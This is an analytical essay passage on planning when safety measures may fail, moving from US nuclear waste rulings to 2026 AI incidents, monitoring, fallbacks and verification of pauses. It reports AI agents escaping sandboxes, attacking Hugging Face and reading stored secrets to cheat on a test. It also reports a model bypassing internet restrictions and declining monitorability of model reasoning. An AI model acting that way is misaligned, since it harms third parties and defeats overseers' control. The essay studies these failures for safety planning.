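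Opponents sued again and lost. In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, accepted a qualitative description of the chance that no repository would open. The NRC's rules required numbers only as far as practicable, and the opponents had not shown how to calculate the probability. The court also accepted the assumption that institutions would not fail, which it thought reasonable and necessary for the analysis. The NRC had conceded that such a failure would be "catastrophic" but judged it a "remote" possibility.

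The ruling is defensible as law, because judges in such cases ask only whether an agency's reasoning was reasonable, and they defer to its technical judgement. A planner would need more than that. When the possible loss is catastrophic, the limit on q can be very low, and calling the chance of failure "remote" does not establish whether it is below that limit. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that institutions will survive for thousands of years, but the NRC could still have calculated how small the chance of failure would need to be for its conclusions to hold.

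Reviews of this kind may soon become narrower. In July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, the same court again stressed deference when it accepted the NRC's decision not to devote more resources to how climate change might contribute to severe accidents. Earlier that month, the NRC had proposed rules that would exclude effects remote in time from its environmental reviews, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). If the NRC applied that exclusion to spent fuel, it could again license reactors without examining what happens if no repository ever opens.

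## What happens when the assumed measure fails

When the American repository for spent nuclear fuel failed to open, everyone could see the failure, and the fuel stayed in storage at the reactors. That failure was expensive but fairly mild. A measure can also fail while the people who rely on it believe it is working, which leaves them no reason to change their plans.

### Four kinds of failure

An assumed measure may never arrive, or may arrive after the hazard has caused some harm. It may work on the systems it was tested on but fail on more capable ones. It may also seem to work when it does not, as when automated research contains errors that no reviewer finds.

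A planner who is still waiting for a measure can't tell whether it is late or will never come. Suppose she thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, with every date equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. After five years without it, the chance that it will never arrive has risen to 33 per cent, and after eight years to 56 per cent. There is no single day on which she learns that the measure has failed, so it is easy to keep moving the date, as the NRC did with the repository.

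A safety measure that works only on weaker systems can have an excellent record until it fails. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of an isolated environment. A newer model, built for long tasks, often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its environment. The isolation had seemed strong partly because the earlier models did not try to get around it.

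### What each combination costs

The cost of a failure depends heavily on whether anyone notices it and whether lock-in has already happened. Suppose the planner from the earlier example has left 69 per cent of a hazard to a later measure that will fail. If she finds out before lock-in, she can deal with the whole hazard using methods she understands, at a total cost of 100 if the late start adds nothing. If she finds out after lock-in, the total cost is 174.9, less anything she can save by limiting the damage. If she mistakes the failure for a success before lock-in, she may raise her reliance on the measure to 91 per cent, which brings the total cost to 219.2.

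| Failure | Noticed before lock-in | Noticed after lock-in | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrives | Cost of known methods, or of giving up the project | Full damage | Unlikely, unless people mistake something else for the measure |
| Arrives late | Cost of waiting | Damage until it arrives | Plans go on using the old date |
| Works only on weaker systems | Loss of the stronger system's benefits | Damage from the stronger system | Developers keep raising capability |
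| Seems to work and does not | Cost of replacing it and rechecking whatever relied on it | Full damage, which may be the first sign | Exposure keeps growing |

An unnoticed failure is less serious before lock-in than after it, because someone may still discover it in time. But the planner's exposure can grow while it goes unnoticed, and that growth may bring lock-in closer.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

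In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had escaped the environments meant to contain them. The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI runs many of its tests in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking skills that were designed to keep the models off the internet. Agents working on separate tasks were also not supposed to communicate. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was sound, but the agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got past both restrictions.

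They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys.

OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking another company's systems because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the continued attacks did not raise their scores.

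OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused, repairs the affected service and resumes testing |
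| 8 July | The agents are communicating and reaching the internet again |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face |

OpenAI understood the problem about eight weeks after the first internet access and about nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack by itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face published its account without knowing who had attacked it, five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

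An OpenAI team saw part of the failure in May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service, and the repair deleted the messages as a side effect. A failure counts as noticed only if someone who understands it also has the authority to act. In assumption-based planning terms, OpenAI had several signposts but had not made any of them a trigger.

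OpenAI had also left out safeguards that might have caught the agents. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the tests without many of the protections in the versions its customers use. When it later applied its usual instructions and software to a similar test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. It also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors it used in the investigation after it knew what to look for.

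Confidence in the sandbox made these omissions look acceptable. This resembles risk compensation. But OpenAI also had a good reason to omit the protections, because testing a restrained model can underestimate what it can do.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings the company missed in May and June fall outside that period, so the public must rely mainly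 on OpenAI's account of what happened to them.

### The incidents at Anthropic

In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that three models breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

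If the tests were misconfigured, Anthropic was relying on isolation that was at least partly missing, and a model would not need to be especially capable to get through it. In that case, the isolation seemed to work but did not, whereas OpenAI's agents got through a barrier that OpenAI had put up and tested.

At least three months passed between the earliest of these tests and the disclosure on 30 July. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look. If so, news of one company's failure led another to discover its own, which is an argument for publishing such failures quickly.

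### The September event at OpenAI

By September, OpenAI had tightened its isolation and required monitoring wherever its more capable models were trained or tested with tools. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to find a person from biographical clues. It was supposed to use only an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to ask a public chatbot questions.

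Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second held, since an alert did reach a human reviewer.

OpenAI was also relying on an alert to lead to a prompt stop. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had said in August that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

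The agent did little harm. It sent 18 questions after a test question about the capital of France, and in four of them it asked for other ways to use the web. OpenAI still abandoned that model's training, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company therefore could not blame the incident on a faulty reward. It partly could in July, because training had rewarded some agents for getting round restrictions.

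### Pauses, a shelved model and new rules

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then resumed this work one workload at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI wanted to run smaller experiments first to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) dates the restart to 28 August.

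The pause after the September event was broader. It covered all training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days. The Greek technology publication InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

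OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests Astra did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still gives Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI noticed this alignment failure before release, so the main consequences were a delay and some lost revenue.

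Continuous monitoring is an ongoing expense, adding about 20 per cent to the computing that OpenAI's monitored work requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) predicts that such costs will reduce profits and delay new models, although OpenAI says it will not pass them directly on to customers.

OpenAI is also rewriting its rules, but some of the remedies are themselves assumed measures. In August it was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules that define its "Critical" level, because it had written most of the original in 2023, before its models could hack on their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases, like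 those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. In October OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It admitted that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Public authorities have also responded. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California sued the company in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state's claims that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

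### On what evidence training resumed

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evidence came mainly from an exercise in which OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

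Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI concluded it had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This narrow claim does not rule out a route that takes effort, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. In the latter case, safety again depends on monitoring and a quick stop.

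A search that finds many flaws suggests that others remain. Two independent teams can estimate how many. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. If both teams consist of copies of the same model, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

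Outside evidence from METR and Redwood Research does not support the decision to resume training. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training restarted.

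The repairs address the faults that the September event revealed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November statement, describes a central "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, instead of relying on each research project to build its own shutdown mechanism. A person or program still has to give the order. OpenAI now also trains its frontier models without live internet access, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

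### Reading the models' reasoning

If isolation can fail, developers depend more on monitoring, much of which consists of reading a model's chain of thought. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to monitor models this way was fragile and could disappear as developers changed how they build and train them.

The July break-in shows how valuable it can be to monitor agents' reasoning. The agents wrote about the attack on Hugging Face so frankly that a monitor would hardly have needed to interpret their words. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before carrying on, and others wrote that it was unethical and refused to take part.

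The reasoning of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. If monitorability falls as models become more capable, reading their reasoning works best on weaker systems.

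A gradual decline can have a sudden effect. Suppose a monitor has a fixed chance of catching each revealing step that an agent takes, and that the chances are independent. This is the probability that it catches the agent at least once:

| Chance of catching each step | 50 revealing steps | 5 revealing steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 1% | 39% | 5% |

A weak monitor will almost certainly catch an agent that spends days leaving traces. If agents become more efficient and also reveal less at each step, the same monitor will usually miss them, so its record of catching long, clumsy attempts is weak evidence that it would catch short, skilful ones.

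OpenAI's answer is to use several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others limit the harm. But like the planner's setbacks, the layers may fail together from a common cause. In July, that cause was OpenAI's decisions about how to run the tests, which removed both the monitors and the customer protections where the sandbox then failed. Greater capability could be another common cause, since it helps a model both escape a sandbox and reveal less.

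OpenAI now seems to think monitorability should limit capability. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have proposed common standards that would require developers to show their safeguards are adequate before their models exceed set levels of capability. For the first such level, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the levels. OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses some improvements in reasoning.

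### Did learning work, or were the failures easy ones?

The events of 2026 support two different conclusions. On the optimistic view, developers learned from their mistakes as engineers usually do. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer, but in September it stopped a run within hours of an alert. It then built a faster way to stop the next one. It accepted real losses by pausing work, and it held back a model that it could have sold. No failure reached lock-in, because the company could still shut the agents down and quarantine the research model's weights (the numbers that make it up).

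The pessimistic view is that developers caught these failures because they were visible and survivable. The July agents caused an outage, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and wrote down what they intended. An agent trying to stay hidden would have avoided most of this. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could stop them once it had found them. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people get. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

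A list of failures that people caught does not show which of these views is right, because both predict such a list. The number of failures that people missed at the time and found only when they looked back is more informative. By that standard the record is poor, and developers were evidently missing a good deal. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic's incidents also came to light months after the earliest of them.

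The optimistic view is nevertheless right about current systems. Their failures have done limited harm, and developers have used those failures to find weaknesses that no earlier test had revealed. Developers can learn this way only if a failure leaves traces and people survive it with the power to correct it. Nothing in the 2026 record shows that either condition will continue to hold for much more capable systems, and the decline in monitorability is a reason to doubt that their failures will leave traces.

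The harm was also limited mostly from the developers' point of view. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test and had no chance to reduce its exposure beforehand. OpenAI could not undo the copying of another company's private data by repairing its sandbox.

If developers keep reviewing old records, the share of breaches they discover late should fall as monitoring improves. But it would also fall if agents became better at leaving no trace, so a developer would need to plant some breaches of its own and count how many its monitors catch.

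## Designing a fallback

Noticing that a safeguard has failed helps only if someone can act on it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had warnings but no trigger. A usable fallback needs a trigger that people can observe before lock-in, an action that is still possible at that point, someone with the authority to take it, and resources set aside for it.

### Trigger and authority

The trigger has to come early enough to allow for every delay that follows it. Suppose a hazard doubles every six months, the developer tests for it every three months, and deciding and acting take another three months. In the worst case, the hazard doubles after it crosses the trigger and before the response is complete, so the developer must set the trigger at half the level it can tolerate. If the hazard doubles every four months, the trigger has to be at 35 per cent of that level.

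Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies the same idea to an imagined project in which the American government takes over the development of human-level AI. She recommends that staff report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the threshold for a halt. Urgent reports would go straight to the top, as in an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

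Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a project in which both engineers and leaders could call an emergency pause, and Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse new training runs. Work would also stop at fixed checkpoints unless staff could show it was safe to continue. These checkpoints are more robust than an alarm because work stops if nobody acts. But she bases her proposals on interviews with experts, not a trial, and she expects that setting good thresholds will take a large research effort.

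### Choosing now, learning, then adjusting

Operations researchers call this kind of problem *two-stage planning with recourse*. The planner makes a first choice under uncertainty, learns something, and then makes a second choice, the recourse, based on what she learned.

In the running example, the planner leaves a share x of a hazard to a later measure that fails with probability 0.2. Without a test, her best plan costs 52.7 on average. A perfect test before she chose would give her the perfect foresight described earlier, so she would pay 17.2 if the measure will work and 100 if it won't. Her average cost would be

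0.8 × 17.2 + 0.2 × 100 = 33.8

The test is therefore worth up to 52.7 − 33.8 = 18.9, and she should refuse to pay more than that for it. An imperfect test is worth less:

| | Chance that a measure that will work passes | Chance that a measure that will fail passes | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 18.9 |
| Good test | 90% | 10% | 10.5 |
| Weak test | 95% | 80% | 1.0 |

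The good test is wrong only one time in ten, but it loses over two fifths of the value. The weak test, which has the same pass rates as the test on a weak model in the earlier example, is almost worthless here. After a pass, the planner lowers her estimate of q only from 0.20 to 0.17, which barely changes her plan.

A perfect test also loses value if the planner has to start before she has the result and removing more of the hazard later takes more resources than removing it at the start.

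| Cost of acting after the result, compared with before | Share of the hazard removed before the result | Average cost | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9% | 33.8 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 times | 10% | 42.5 | 10.2 |
| 2 times | 12% | 47.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 times | 18% | 51.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.85 times or more | 31% | 52.7 | 0 |

If late action costs twice as much and the measure turns out not to work, she removes only 60 per cent of the hazard and accepts the damage from the rest, because removing more would cost more than the damage it prevented. If late action costs 3.85 times as much, the test result is worth nothing to her, because she would follow the plan she would have chosen without a test.

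### Pathways that keep options open

Most real plans have more than two stages. For these, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, a method that grew out of Dutch water management. The planner lists the possible actions, works out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and maps which other actions she could switch to at that point. She chooses her first action partly for the options it leaves open, and watches for signs that she will soon need to switch.

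Suppose a town's dike can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, and a storm barrier to replace it would take 20 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the town must order the barrier by the time the rise reaches 30 centimetres. If the sea rises by 2 centimetres a year, it must order by 10 centimetres. The town must also keep the barrier's site empty, because selling it for housing would remove the option to build, even while the dike still works.

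In AI, the equivalent of the empty site is a method that developers keep ready but do not yet use. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example. It is unclear whether AI systems trained by current methods will come to resist being shut down. If they do, developers would benefit from being able to switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. But they could switch quickly only if someone had already made that method work on large models. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for a second method while the first one seems fine.

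### Shared causes of failure

A fallback is useless if whatever disables the main measure disables the fallback too. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose a shared cause disables all three 5 per cent of the time, and their other failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But all three now fail together about 5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often.

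A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. A safeguard that failed half the time but was unaffected by the shared cause would cut the joint failure rate to 2.5 per cent. A developer can therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard without that weakness than from a good one that has it.

Dung and Mai studied how much alignment techniques share weaknesses. They considered seven techniques and seven general conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model learning early in training to pretend to be aligned. For each pair, they judged from the literature whether the condition created a non-negligible chance that the technique would fail.

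Three of the techniques are cheap to add to companies' existing training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. The second replaces the human raters with an AI system that follows written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three can fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, if the model is deceptive from early on, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. They can also fail if a model generalises badly from its alignment training, or if training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave more widely.

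Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Early deception could undermine this technique, but collusion would not. Combining the two would cover nearly all the listed conditions except bad generalisation, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

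These are judgements by Dung and Mai, who did no experiments and call their analysis exploratory. Their table marks one technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text describes it as possibly prone to both. Techniques that share a possible cause of failure may not often fail together, so the analysis gives no figure to replace the 5 per cent above. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a misaligned model can do. However, the three techniques that fit most easily into current practice share enough possible causes of failure that a developer should not multiply their failure rates as though they were independent.

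### A coordinated slowdown

Slowing development does not depend on any alignment technique, so it should still be possible if all of them fail. But a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor.

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, Pachocki and Leike, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that industry, governments and society may need the option to buy time, but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Their one request was for the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They wanted governments to prepare a fallback but left open what would trigger it, and they did not call for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated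 research*. By September, Amodei had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

A government can already hold back a product within its own country. Fortune (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks because of American export controls. Stopping a company from developing a model in private is harder. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless suggest that it may be good to start with domestic rules. They argue that these rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

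*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time a leader would have if it stopped. In the model, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so it needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. The 81 per cent is derived from Gan's assumptions, not measured. To slow down for longer without losing its lead, the leader would need an agreement, and each side will want to check that the other is keeping it.

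### What inspectors could verify

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. For detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which is closest to what a fallback needs, its answer was "no" in 2025 and "maybe" after the same effort.

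*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, one to record data passing between chips and the other to record physical signs such as power use. The other three are protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think states could use these last three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Such a state could probably evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them.

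That research was still at an early stage in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Amodo, a company with an interest in the matter because it develops verification tools, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims are most important to verify.

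Rival states would also have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If a cheat slips in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one of them. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95 per cent. Both figures assume that inspectors recognise a compromised device when they examine it.

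Undeclared chips are a harder problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. In one study, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

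These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Researchers using public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than these researchers.

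Research is even harder to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to create about half of the new methods used in two leading models. No inspector could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so learning which ideas matter takes far more computing power, which is easier to detect. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants and automated code reviews, but some are not ready to use.

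A slowdown that covers only large training runs would leave other AI research free to continue. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes or that a rival could steal. He therefore wants outside auditors to verify how each company divides its computing power among AI research, safety and serving customers.

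### The case for cruder means

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that a slowdown could begin without new technology. They propose that China and the United States place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies had declared. There is a precedent for such inspections in nuclear arms control, where American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for over two decades.

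Other work supports the claim that some methods are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately.

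Choussat and Khoja disagree with Harack and colleagues largely about secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the AI systems in question, and that states will accept only checks that protect their secrets. Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would see trade secrets, but argue that rival states can steal most of these anyway. Governments can make a good deal now if they accept the loss of secrecy; otherwise they will have to wait for the devices. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, carries the more optimistic claim that verification which protects private data is already possible for AI. However, a method can work for one computation long before states have installed it in data centres and tried hard to defeat it.

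Inspectors inside known companies also wouldn't see a secret site, so the proposal still depends on accounting for the missing chips. And a cheap partial check may not restrict the training it targets. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post about limiting communication between data centres, warns that such limits might do little to slow reinforcement learning, which needs little communication. A developer could do most of the work on chips under inspection and calculate the model updates on a small number of hidden ones.

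### How long a pause could last

An agreement to pause may also get harder to keep over time. In Gan's model, two countries, a leader and a follower, stop improving their models but go on adding chips. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has until the follower catches up to respond. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because the follower has more chips by then. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

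Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but nothing in his main example comes close to the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Better verification tools would therefore help even if inspectors could begin without them, because a pause that is possible at first may not last long enough to be useful.

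### The cost of keeping a fallback

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest choosing fallback preparations that are cheap, or that are useful for other reasons even if the danger never appears. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they argue that without preparation now, the kind of slowdown they prefer will be impossible later. They also fear that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. If they are right, governments that prepare no fallback may have to improvise a worse one.

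One objection to a fallback is that people who have one will work less hard on the main plan. Suppose that, in the running example, a fallback gives the planner a perfect and timely test, lets her act on the result at no extra cost, and takes 5 to maintain. Her average cost at q = 0.2 is then 38.8, compared with 52.7 without the fallback. Reduced effort would have to raise q to about 0.37 before the fallback did more harm than good. But if acting after the result costs twice as much, the fallback saves only about 0.5 after upkeep, and a rise in q to 0.204 would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore strong mainly against poor fallbacks, which people may rely on just as much as good ones.

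Who bears the losses when the fallback is used also affects the developer's incentives. A developer that must stop and lose sales if a safety measure fails has a strong reason to make the measure work, but the fallback gives it no such reason if the public bears the losses instead.

A fallback also encourages risk compensation. With the good fallback, the planner leaves 91 per cent of the hazard to the later measure, up from 69 per cent. If both the measure and the fallback fail, she loses 219.2 instead of 174.9, in addition to the upkeep. She should therefore rehearse the fallback before she increases her exposure. A government that counts on an international slowdown could begin with a trial inspection of a single data centre.

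## What became of AI companies' promises to pause

An AI company can also write its own fallback without waiting for governments or inspectors. The usual form is an *if-then commitment*, a promise to pause development if a model reaches a certain capability before a specified safeguard is ready. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon until filters reliably block requests for such help.

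Such a promise lets a company start work before anyone has invented Y, the safeguard its plan assumes. If researchers finish Y before the trigger, X, the company doesn't have to pause. If they don't, the company falls back on the pause, which stops exposure from growing while they catch up.

For the pause to happen when it should, five other things have to go right. The company has to define X and Y clearly, and its tests have to detect X in time. Its leaders then have to admit that the model has reached X, stop work even if rivals carry on, and resist rewriting the rule. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the company will pause only about 33 per cent of the times it should. A promise to pause is therefore also an assumed measure, with its own chance of failing.

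### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

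Anthropic's promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. The company now uses ASL-3 safeguards, and GovAI notes that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards above them. It had originally committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that it dropped this commitment in March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. That may well be true, but without a clear definition of the ASL-4 standards, outsiders could not have judged whether Anthropic had met them.

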